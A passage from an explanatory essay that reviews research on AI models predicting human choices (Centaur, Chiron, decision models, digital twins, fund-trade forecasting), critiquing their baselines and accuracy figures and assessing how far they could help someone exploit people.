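| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but did not change the underlying task. Using three slot machines was a slightly bigger change, but Psych-101 already had experiments with two machines and with more than three. The psychologists' model did so badly on the three-machine task because the researchers had fitted it to a two-machine task and reused those settings.

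The logical reasoning test was the furthest from the training data. Centaur's predictions were better than Llama's, but may still have been poor. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions did too, a model that gave each answer a 20% probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

The comparison on familiar experiments also makes Centaur look a little better than it should. Binz and his co-authors fitted each psychological model once, for everybody, and then applied it to new people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant and test them on that participant's remaining choices.

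Centaur does something similar without any refitting, because its input includes the person's earlier choices. Those choices seem to matter a lot to its accuracy. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on taking money now or later, Centaur scored better than the estimated noise ceiling, which is possible because the estimate treats each choice separately and ignores patterns across a session. When the researchers made Centaur predict every choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the psychologists' models, at about half of the estimated ceiling.

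In those two experiments, Centaur's advantage came from using each individual's earlier choices in the session. This individual-level prediction works for people new to the model, but only after they have made some choices in the same task.

### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

The best-known criticism of Centaur also concerns its reliance on earlier choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when the text didn't describe any task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the choice history was missing. Centaur may therefore have learned that people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, without learning how they respond to the task.

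Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. (Live Science gives the order as "Please choose option A".) Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. It did best with the full text on every task, so it was using at least some of the information they removed.

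The model may have understood the order to output J and still ignored it, because the text after the order recorded a real person pressing a mixture of keys. Someone reading that record would conclude that this person wasn't following the order, and would predict more of the same. The first few choices are a fairer test, because the record doesn't yet show that the person is ignoring the order.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much broader test with eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way. For each of 27 experiments, they measured how much of a model's learning survived when they removed parts of the text:

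(ln *k* − penalty with parts removed) / (ln *k* − penalty with the full text),

where *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the penalty for guessing at random. With two options, ln *k* is 0.69. If the full text gives a penalty of 0.49 and the reduced text gives 0.59, half of the learning has survived.

| What the model could read | Learning that survived |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
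| Layout of each trial and the choices, with the details blanked out | −12% |
| Earlier choices and a list of possible actions | −26% |

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found. But without details of what people saw and what their choices earned, the models did worse than random guessing. The shortcut that Xie and Zhu found exists in some tasks, but on average it can't explain how well these models predict.

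The negative scores probably understate how much information the choice history contains. Oh and Gobet's models had never trained on texts with the details blanked out, so covariate shift could have made them confidently wrong. Measuring that information would require training a new model on the choice history alone.

The shortcut becomes a problem when an exploiter wants to change what the person sees. A seller deciding between two offers needs to know how the customer will react to each, but a model that uses only past purchases would make the same prediction for both. Not every exploiter would have this problem. Hagelbarger's penny-matching machine beat its opponents using only the record of recent wins and choices.

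### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

Namazova and colleagues raise a criticism more relevant to steering. They let Centaur play whole sessions alone, feeding its own choices back to it in place of a person's. In one task, the first button paid off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these rates swapped halfway through. People usually change buttons several trials after the swap. Centaur shifted only weakly, and in some runs not at all, although it had predicted individual choices in this task better than Llama.

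Both can be true. For example, if someone stays with the same button 90% of the time, a program that always predicts "the same as last time" is right 90% of the time. But if the program played on its own, it would press one button forever, and it does not model what makes the person switch.

An adversary like the one in the two-button experiment needs that knowledge. Its training depends on the learner model's own choices, so small errors can build up over 100 rounds. Centaur might therefore not be able to replace the small single-task network, even though it scores well at predicting one choice at a time.

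The evidence on this point is mixed. In the button-swapping task, Namazova's team compared Centaur with simulated players that followed a learning formula, not with people. They used human data for another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur didn't reproduce that pattern. Binz and his co-authors had run Centaur on the same type of task and found that it earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Both results can hold, because two players can earn similar totals through different choices.

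Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, in which the player must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. A model built for the task both predicted and imitated people's choices better than Centaur did. Centaur kept following old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

### Criticisms of Centaur as a theory

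Several of Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether copying human behaviour is evidence of human-like thinking. These objections matter to psychologists, but they don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate or less useful to someone who wants to exploit people.

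Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, so it can behave in wildly implausible ways after a simple change to an experiment. People forget a long list of digits and can't press a key instantly. This objection affects prediction as well as explanation, because a model without those limits could show superhuman memory or reaction times and so mispredict what people do. The risk is greatest in situations unlike the training data, because Centaur has seen where people fail in familiar experiments.

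There is some evidence that Centaur captures how long people take to decide. Binz and his co-authors compared nearly 4 million recorded response times with how uncertain each model was about the choice. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for the response times better than Llama's or that of the psychologists' models. This is a prediction of human response times, and it doesn't limit how fast Centaur itself can respond.

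Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings and received no response before publication. The team's next paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), addressed whether Centaur works beyond its training data. It introduced Psych-201, which contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that Centaur had not trained on, its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The standard error was 0.10, so the improvement is probably real, though small by the usual conventions.

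### Smaller models and the limits of more data

Oh and Gobet gave larger adapters to a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, and it matched Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments. Their eight main models all had average penalties between 0.51 and 0.54, whatever their size. Doubling the training data helped less each time. For their largest model, successive doublings reduced the penalty by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

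Oh and Gobet suggest that such models are close to the noise ceiling for familiar experiments. If so, even a near-perfect predictor would typically give people's actual choices a probability of only about 60%. But as with the chess models, these models could all have levelled off because they lack the same information. Psych-101 includes very little about who the participants are.

The results were very different on 18 new experiments from Psych-201, where only three of Oh and Gobet's fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had 14 billion parameters. Larger models did clearly better, with no sign of levelling off. Training on records of human choices was the main source of improvement on familiar tasks, but a larger general model could help more on an unfamiliar one.

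Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. The gap between the raw and assistant versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in its later Qwen3.5 models. One possible reason is that this training rewards correct answers, while people often give wrong ones.

### Three numbers for a person

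Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, use an ordinary language model without fine-tuning it. They give the model a short description of a player, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and ask what that player would do in a game. The numbers, here (2, 4), are the type vector. The researchers try different traits and levels until the model's choices match the human ones as closely as possible.

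They applied the method to 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from classic economic games, including the trust game. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match the spread of human choices closely. Each trait has five levels, which gives 5³ = 125 possible types.

A close match to the spread doesn't show which type each person belongs to, so Jackson and colleagues also looked at 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. They hid each person's choice in one game, found the type that best fitted their other choices, and used it to predict the hidden one. They compared the results with those of machine-learning models trained on how people played the hidden game. They report that their types fitted almost all the players well compared with these models, although some people were much harder to fit than others.

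An exploiter could use a type that carries over from one game to another. For example, someone's cautious choices in a gamble could help a program decide how to bargain with them later. These people had made only about five decisions each, whereas the personal chess models needed thousands of games. But economic games are simple and closely related, and a prediction "close" to a person's actual offer may still be too inaccurate to exploit. Jackson and colleagues also warn against taking the labels literally, since a person who fits "Trust: 5 out of 5" may not be trusting in everyday life.

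### Decision models and the spread of a population

Decision models, a type of AI model that became popular in late 2026, take a description of a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Companies use them to decide, for example, which customer requests to handle first. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight ordinary language models as stand-ins for people. None of the models was specially trained on human choices for this purpose, so they are alternatives to Centaur more than successors to it.

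Language models tend to give the most common human answer far too often. This can make them look more human than people do. One of the tests that Saxena and colleagues used picks one answer from the model and one from a person, and awards a win to the model if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always answers A wins half the time. If a second person takes the model's place, that person wins only

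0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.31,

or 31% of the time. Saxena and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the whole spread of answers matched.

In a survey about how American households would react to an unexpected change in earnings, most of the language models did worse on this measure than a prediction that all seven answers were equally likely. The four leading decision models did better than every language model. In economic games, the decision models also matched the spread of choices better, but the language models were better at finding the most common answer.

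The third test used a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, often at different pay. People's choices shifted gradually as the pay gap changed. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, but the language models' choices switched almost all at once from one job to the other.

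An employer who sets one wage for everybody needs to know that curve, but not what any particular applicant would accept. Decision models could therefore help someone exploit people without predicting individual choices. They were also roughly 10 to 100 times faster than the language models, which makes it practical to try many wages or prices on a simulated population.

The results may be too favourable, because all the human data were public before the models were trained and may have been in some models' training data. The models also rarely chose at random, whereas 25% to 30% of the real applicants apparently weren't paying attention. Saxena and colleagues removed those applicants' estimated effect before comparing the curves, but a real employer would have to deal with them.

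### Chiron and personal records

Chiron is designed to predict individuals more directly. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, fine-tuned a language model on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and the results of social science experiments. They used 288,307 person records and about 1.4 million decisions, including the test data. The model learned three tasks at once: scoring people on 109 psychological traits, predicting their answers to questions it hadn't seen them answer, and simulating how groups respond in experiments.

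On individual predictions in 29 areas, Chiron was right 50.4% of the time on average, compared with between 39.3% and 41.8% for the leading general language models. Its lead over the strongest of these was 8.6 percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms. The improvement of up to 28.4% that Ye and colleagues report is also relative, and compares Chiron with the weakest.

The 50.4% figure is hard to judge on its own because some questions have many more options than others. One asks people to rate on a ten-point scale whether cheating on taxes is ever justifiable, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer to each question could do much better than random guessing, and would be a better baseline than a chatbot.

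Most of the "behaviour" is also self-reported. Chiron reads some of a person's answers and predicts others from the same questionnaire, which often asks about related things. This is very different from predicting whether the person will actually cheat on their taxes. Ye and colleagues report that the model also predicts answers to questionnaires they left out of its prediction training, so it has not simply memorised how the answers within each questionnaire are related.

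More worryingly, Chiron can also be used to guess from someone's social media posts which mental-health condition they have. Someone trying to exploit people might find a moderately accurate guess about a vulnerability more useful than an accurate prediction of a survey answer. But Chiron's trait scores are still rough. Their average correlation with people's own reports was 0.39, so they accounted for about 15% of the variation between people. The correlations for general language models were between 0.32 and 0.35.

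Chiron's largest gain was in simulating groups. An experiment's effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages differ by 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 1 point, the effect size is 0.5. If simulated people vary less, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, the same difference gives an effect size of 2.5. In studies Chiron had not trained on, its effect sizes were off by 0.22 on average, while those of general language models were off by between 1.3 and 3.9. A model that exaggerates every effect would make weak advertising messages look powerful to someone choosing between them.

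Chiron's results seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper, but Chiron mostly predicts answers to questionnaires, while Binz and colleagues predicted choices in laboratory tasks. They gave language models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus any available diagnoses or questionnaire results, and found that these details had almost no effect on predictions of individual choices. Someone's answers to ten personality questions may help a lot in predicting their answer to an eleventh, but very little in predicting which slot machine they will try next. Digital twins built from survey answers face the same problem when used to predict choices.

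### People with something to hide

The volunteers who produced all this data had little reason to mislead anyone about what they would do next. Most were playing for small sums or answering anonymously, and nobody was using their earlier choices against them. Negotiators, fraudsters and poker players do have a reason to mislead, and can act so that their past choices are a misleading guide to their next ones.

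Suppose 80% of people in some setting are reliable partners and 20% intend to cheat. In the training data, reliable people cooperate 90% of the time and cheats cooperate 30% of the time, because the cheats gain nothing by pretending. After someone cooperates five times in a row, a model that has learned these rates raises its odds that the person is reliable from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.9/0.3)⁵ = 972 to 1.

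Suppose the cheats realise that a program is watching, and cooperate 90% of the time until the stakes are high. The five choices then contain no information about who is a cheat, so the true odds are still 4 to 1. More data of the old sort would make the model more confident but no more accurate.

This problem is much smaller when people don't know that anyone is predicting them. Shoppers and social media users usually behave much as they would if no one were predicting them, so their records are more like those of volunteers than those of poker players.

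None of these studies used Centaur, type vectors, decision models or Chiron to steer anyone. The researchers compared the models with choices that people had already made, or with simulated players, whereas the trained adversary in the two-button task had to change what new people did. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that someone could misuse models like theirs, but argue that training on abstract laboratory tasks limits the risk. Cost is not much of a barrier, because Centaur is free to download, as are Oh and Gobet's models, and the smallest ones that match Centaur on familiar experiments can run on an ordinary laptop.

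## Digital twins: predicting one person's answers

A digital twin is a language model given one person's past answers and asked to respond as that person. Like Chiron, it is meant to predict individuals, but it doesn't require training a new model. The person's answers go into the model's instructions, so anyone who knows enough about someone can build a twin of them with an ordinary chatbot.

### From an interview to a simulated person

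The best-known twins simulate about 1,000 Americans. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how they were built. The first version used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the figures below come from a late-2026 revision that used Claude Opus 5.5.

In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. To predict a participant's answers, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript and up to four survey questions, and told it to imitate the person. The participants answered the same questions themselves after the interview, and again about two weeks later.

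Most of the questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

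Participants also played five economic games for real money, including the trust game. For these games, the score is the average gap between the predicted and actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Prediction based on | Survey answers matched | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The sample's most common answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
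| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The headline figure for these twins is higher than anything in the table because it divides their accuracy by people's own consistency. For the interview twins, that gives

69.4 / 79.5 ≈ 87%.

The equivalent figure in the 2024 version was 85%. Dividing is reasonable because a predictor shouldn't be marked down when people change their minds. The same calculation gives 75% for a rule that always picks the most common answer, so the useful part of the scale runs from 75% to 100%. The interview twins get about halfway along that range, or two-thirds of the way with the survey answers added. Demographics alone get only about a twentieth of the way.

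Much of the gain is possible without a two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, preserving about three-quarters of the improvement over predictions from demographics.

In the games, the extra information didn't help. No twin did meaningfully better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers and choices, which reduced the error to 0.24, but the model predicted nearly the same choice for everyone. The games are a small part of the study, but they matter most for exploitation because people had money at stake in them. The type vectors in the previous section used people's choices in other games, which may predict such choices better than anything people say about themselves.

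### The Columbia test

A survey twin's answers are easier to get right if it has been given the person's answers to similar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) set a harder test. The team, mostly at Columbia University, started with an existing set of twins, each containing one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The questions took people nearly two and a half hours to complete and included personality scales, reasoning tests and choices about money.

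The researchers then invited the real people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

Accuracy in this study is not the share of exact matches. For each outcome, it is

1 − (average gap between twin and person) / (range of the scale).

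If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Squaring it gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
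| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 3.9% |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.1% |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.6% |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 | 0.0% |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers about personality, reasoning and money to 14 demographic facts raised the model's accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers improved correlation more, but the full twins' correlation was 0.197, which leaves about 96% of the variation unexplained. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence. A model given no information about the person reached 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's predictions changed with the wording.

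### Why accuracy can look high

Suppose people answer a question by moving a slider from 0 to 100, and their answers are spread evenly along it. Guessing 50 for everyone will be wrong by 25 on average and score 0.75, which is as good as the full twins' average. Where people's answers bunch together, a constant guess near the middle of the bunch scores even higher.

Accuracy scores can also fail to reflect a real improvement. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins' answers show correctly which person feels less in control.

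For an exploiter, then, correlation is often the better measure. A seller who can approach only some customers needs to know who is most likely to say yes, and the twins' answers can help identify them even if those answers are all too high. If answers follow a bell curve, twins with a correlation of 0.197 would correctly pick the higher scorer from two random people about 56% of the time, against 55% using demographics. If half of all customers would accept an offer, and the seller approached only the 10% whose twins gave the most favourable answers, about 64% of them would accept, compared with about 60% if the seller chose the 10% by demographics.

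So the twins would help someone who has thousands of targets, but they would be almost useless against a single person. Demographics alone would provide most of the same benefit, and they are much cheaper to collect than 500 answers.

Comparing correlations from different studies can also be misleading. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team reported much higher correlations in 2024, but calculated them across each person's answers to many questions. Nearly everyone agrees with certain statements and disagrees with certain others, so a model that predicts only the most common answers can score well on that measure for every person without helping to tell two people apart.

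### Is the model at fault, or the information?

The Columbia researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey. None did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, possibly because Centaur's underlying model is older or because the questions differed so much from its training data.

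They also tried XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, and trained it on other participants' answers to the new question. Even with 650 people in the training data, the correlation between its predictions and new people's answers stayed below 0.29, which means it explained less than about 8% of the variation. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, which is impressive because they had seen nobody's answers to the question.

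Peng and colleagues conclude that the 500 answers contain limited information about how people would respond in the new studies. That seems right, though a larger training set might have produced a result above 0.29, since 650 people is a small sample when each comes with more than 500 answers.

This probably explains most of the difference from Park's results. Decision trees did well there too, matching 72.6% of the survey answers when they could use demographics and a person's other answers in the same survey. A person's views on religion and politics predict their other views on those subjects well, but are much less useful for predicting whether they will share a news story or fall for a hidden fee.

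### Five systematic errors

The researchers identified five patterns in the Columbia twins' mistakes. Park's team later looked for similar problems in its own simulations, using Claude Opus 5.5 with both interviews and surveys.

| Error | Columbia twins | Park's combined simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Too alike | Less varied than people on 154 of 164 outcomes | 87% of people's spread, up from 70% with demographics |
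| Stereotyped | Closer to a demographics-only twin than to the real person | Slightly closer to the real person |
| Better for some groups | More accurate for richer, more educated and politically moderate people | Gaps by education and income no larger than those in people's own consistency |
| Slanted views | More trusting of people and more comfortable with technology | Almost no political lean |
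| Too rational | Knew too much and missed some common biases | No improvement over demographics |

The first four errors look fixable, at least for survey questions close to the information the model was given. The last is a bigger obstacle to exploitation, which often depends on knowing where people make mistakes.

One of the Columbia studies tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed one. Someone who used them to test a new subscription trick might therefore conclude that it wouldn't work, while testing a famous old one might only reproduce textbook findings.

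Twins can also predict the direction of an effect correctly but greatly misjudge its size. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on people and simulations. The combined simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations based on demographics alone. But they ranked the experiments well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. This could be useful to an advertiser choosing between five messages, who mainly needs the ranking, although five experiments are too few to rely on.

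One possible remedy is to give twins records of what people do. Park and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted someone's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use, collected with consent. Technology companies already hold records of this kind, and collecting them doesn't require interviews. We would therefore learn more about the risk of exploitation from a public test of this approach, as thorough as Columbia's, than from another survey study.

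### Predicting who will fall for a framing trick

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) directly tested whether a model can predict biased choices from a conversation. In the study, 1,648 people talked to a chatbot, which then gave them one of six choice problems.

Three of the problems tested framing, where describing the same facts differently changes what people choose. In one, 100 people are trapped in a tunnel. Some participants read that plan A will certainly save 25 people and plan B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read that 75 people will die under plan A. The remaining problems tested status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. For example, people chose between two university jobs, and some read that they already held one of them.

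Before people saw the problem, the chatbot asked them either easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music, or hard ones that required arithmetic and memory. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's choice from the problem alone, from the problem and the person's demographics, or from both plus the conversation.

| Problem | Problem alone | With demographics | With conversation too |
|---|---|---|---|
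| Tunnel rescue | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant distance in miles or minutes | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Car or public transport | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Safety budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Inherited investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| University job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

Most of the large apparent gain from the conversation on the transport and investment problems could come from the model moving towards the more popular option. Each problem had only two options, so reversing the predictions of a model that is right 28% of the time would make it right 72% of the time. Reversing the predictions in the first column gives 66% for transport, which beats the result with the conversation, and 72% for investment, which is only 4 points below it. This requires knowing in advance that the model is usually wrong, but no information about the person.

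Pilli and Nallur also replaced people's replies with random text, and accuracy barely changed, so the model can't have been learning much about individuals from what they said. It may have been responding to the chatbot's side of the conversation, including how hard the questions were.

The researchers compared each model with people on every problem, after both easy and hard conversations, which gave 12 cases. A model matched people if it showed a bias where they did, or no bias where they didn't. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 cases and the newer GPT-5 in 4. Telling GPT-5 to be highly susceptible to biases raised its score to 8, but the same instruction lowered GPT-4.1's to 7, because GPT-4.1 then showed biases that people didn't have.

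The results for people are more useful to a manipulator than the predictions. In the tunnel problem, the framing effect after an easy conversation was about the size of a shift from 50% to 60% of people choosing an option. After a hard conversation, it was about the size of a shift from 50% to 83%. The effect also grew in the transport problem, but not in the restaurant problem, and status quo bias didn't change reliably. A chatbot could exploit this by wearing people out before making an offer, without predicting anything about the individual.

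### What companies can show

Companies that sell predictions of individuals rarely publish enough to judge them by these standards. In November 2026, the New York start-up millionways launched Thorsten-4, a "Large Psychology Model" that builds profiles of people from interviews, emails and calls. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) reports that the company claims 90% predictive accuracy, based on research with more than 7,000 participants, and says it checked the results against psychological assessments and people's later behaviour.

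The figure means little unless you know what the model predicted and what the baseline was. On one outcome in the Columbia data, the feeling of lacking control, the full twins had an accuracy of 0.907, which a company could advertise as 91%, but twins given only demographic information scored 0.892.

Research on language gives some reason for doubt as well. One long-established method counts how often people use different kinds of words, such as pronouns or emotional terms. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that across studies of more than 85,000 people, these counts explained about 5% of the variation in self-reported personality. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, close to that of the Columbia twins. A modern language model can take in far more than word counts, so Thorsten-4 may do better, but the company would have to demonstrate this on new people, after specifying which behaviour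 it will predict.

Simile has stronger public evidence because three of its founders, including Park, co-wrote the study. Another co-author holds shares in the company. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before Simile existed, but revised the paper afterwards. The participants consented only to academic use of their data, so the published results are evidence for the general method but don't test Simile's product.

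Trading offers a clearer test than personality, because a correct prediction should make money. Millionways says an unnamed hedge fund began using signals from the company's model to trade a $50 million portfolio in the second quarter of 2026. The company cites a 37% return, but MoveTheNeedle.news reports that this figure came from testing and did not deduct trading costs, and that the company gave no figure at launch for what the fund had earned.

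## Fund managers and judges: professionals whose decisions are on record

American mutual funds, which invest savers' pooled money, have to publish lists of the shares they own, so anyone can check a forecast of a fund's trades against what the fund later did. Outsiders can't yet check Thorsten-4's predictions this way. Courts publish their rulings too, and researchers have used computational methods to predict judges' votes for decades. A fund manager whose next trade is obvious can lose money to other traders, but most people want judges to be fairly predictable.

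### Buy, sell or hold

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, studied 1,706 funds whose managers choose American shares, using 5.4 million records from 1990 to 2023. Each record covers one fund's holding in one company at the end of one quarter. They trained a neural network to predict whether the fund would buy more of those shares, sell some or hold them over the next quarter.

A change of less than 1% in the number of shares a fund owns, in either direction, counts as a hold. For a fund with 100,000 shares, selling 900 is therefore a hold, while selling 1,100 and selling all of them both count as sales. The network doesn't predict how much a fund will trade, or on which day of the quarter.

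The network is recurrent, like the learner models in the laboratory tasks. Its inputs include the fund's recent returns, the money savers have paid in or withdrawn, the company's size and share-price record, interest rates, what similar funds have been doing, and the fund's holdings of the company's stock over the past six quarters. The researchers trained it on five years of a fund's record and tested it on the next two, then moved both periods forward by a quarter and repeated the process. Training on a single fund's record comes close to predicting an individual's decisions, although the average fund has 3.6 managers.

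The network was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline that always predicts whatever the fund did most often in the training period. The network's error rate was therefore 29% rather than 48%, a reduction of about 40%.

That score counts only stocks that the fund had held throughout the previous eight quarters, so it leaves out decisions to buy into a new company. The baseline is also rather weak. A rule that repeats the fund's last action on each stock would be almost as simple and might do much better than 52%, but Cohen and colleagues don't report results for one.

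Some of the holds may also be artificial. Certain funds reported their holdings only twice a year, and the researchers filled the gaps by carrying the last figures forward. A fund that reported in June and December would therefore appear to hold everything from June to September, whatever it really did, and a network could learn that pattern. But American regulators have required quarterly reports since 2004, and accuracy didn't fall afterwards, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

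### Are unpredictable managers better?

Managers were harder to predict when they had more of their own money in the fund, faced more competing funds or worked in larger teams. They were easier to predict when they had been in the job longer or ran several funds at once. Within a fund, the largest holdings were the hardest to predict, perhaps because managers give them the most thought.

Some of these differences are small. In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, conference slides on an earlier draft, Reuter (2025) calculates that a difference of one standard deviation in managers' own stakes changes accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while the same difference in team size changes it by 0.4 points. He thinks the proper calculation would give even smaller figures. The same arithmetic for fund size gives a change of almost 3,000 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there is presumably a mistake in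 the units.

Cohen and colleagues then sorted the funds into five groups by predictability and compared each fund's return with the average for its category. Over the next four quarters, the least predictable group beat its peers by 0.36%, while the most predictable group fell behind by 0.42%. The gap, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.79%, or $79 on a $10,000 investment. Adjusting for common sources of risk barely changes it. The gap is smaller than the 1.26% that the average fund charged in annual expenses.

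Reuter argues that predictable funds could do badly because of their customers, even if their managers were as skilled as anyone else. If savers keep moving money in and out of a fund, its manager has to invest the new money and sell shares to repay the people who leave. That trading may be easy to predict, and he cites earlier research linking it to lower returns. He therefore isn't convinced by the obvious interpretation, that skilled managers think for themselves and weaker ones follow habits. He suggests testing skill on trades that managers didn't have to make.

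Cohen and colleagues' negative coefficient on flows links money coming in with less predictable trading, and money going out with more. This is because their measure is positive when savers add money and negative when they withdraw it. They report instead that large flows in either direction go with less predictable trading. If anything, the estimate supports Reuter's explanation for funds that have to sell, but it can't settle the question because the problem with the units affects it too.

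Reuter also considers predicting whether a manager will buy, sell or hold only a first step, because copying the manager would require knowing the amount and timing of each trade. He distinguishes predicting what someone will do from being able to replicate it. Fund companies already know why their managers trade and how the trades turn out, so he expects tools like this one to mostly help outsiders, including competitors, learn what the companies already know.

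### Trading ahead of a fund

A forecast of a fund's sale is most valuable when the fund must sell. Suppose withdrawals force a fund to sell a million shares, which will push the price from $50 to $48. A trader who knows this in advance can borrow shares in the same company, sell them at $50 and buy them back at $48. The trader makes $2 a share before costs, and the fund may get a worse price because the trader sold first.

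People do make money from such trades. Coval and Stafford (2007), in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets*, found that American funds with heavy withdrawals pushed down share prices when they sold the same shares, and that investors who traded against them earned significant returns. Shive and Yun (2013), in *Are Mutual Funds Sitting Ducks?*, found signs that some hedge funds traded ahead of mutual funds' predictable purchases and sales. The effect was stronger when funds had to publish their holdings every quarter. Traders using these strategies forecast how much money savers will move, so they don't need a detailed model of how the manager thinks.

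Index funds are even easier to predict, because they aim to own whatever is in a published list such as the S&P 500. When the list's owner announces that a company will join, the funds have to buy its shares around a known date. Traders can buy first and sell to them at a higher price. But Greenwood and Sammon (2022), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that the average abnormal price rise for a company joining the S&P 500 fell from over 7% in the 1990s to under 1% in the 2010s, even though index funds had grown enormously. One likely reason is that many more traders were ready for the purchases.

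Cohen and colleagues did not test whether anyone could trade profitably against the funds in their study, and doing so with their forecasts alone would be difficult. A fund may publish its holdings about two months after a quarter ends, so an outsider may not have the latest figures until most of the quarter being forecast is over. An outsider who knew that a fund would sell at least 1% of a holding at some point in that quarter would also still know little about how far the price would move.

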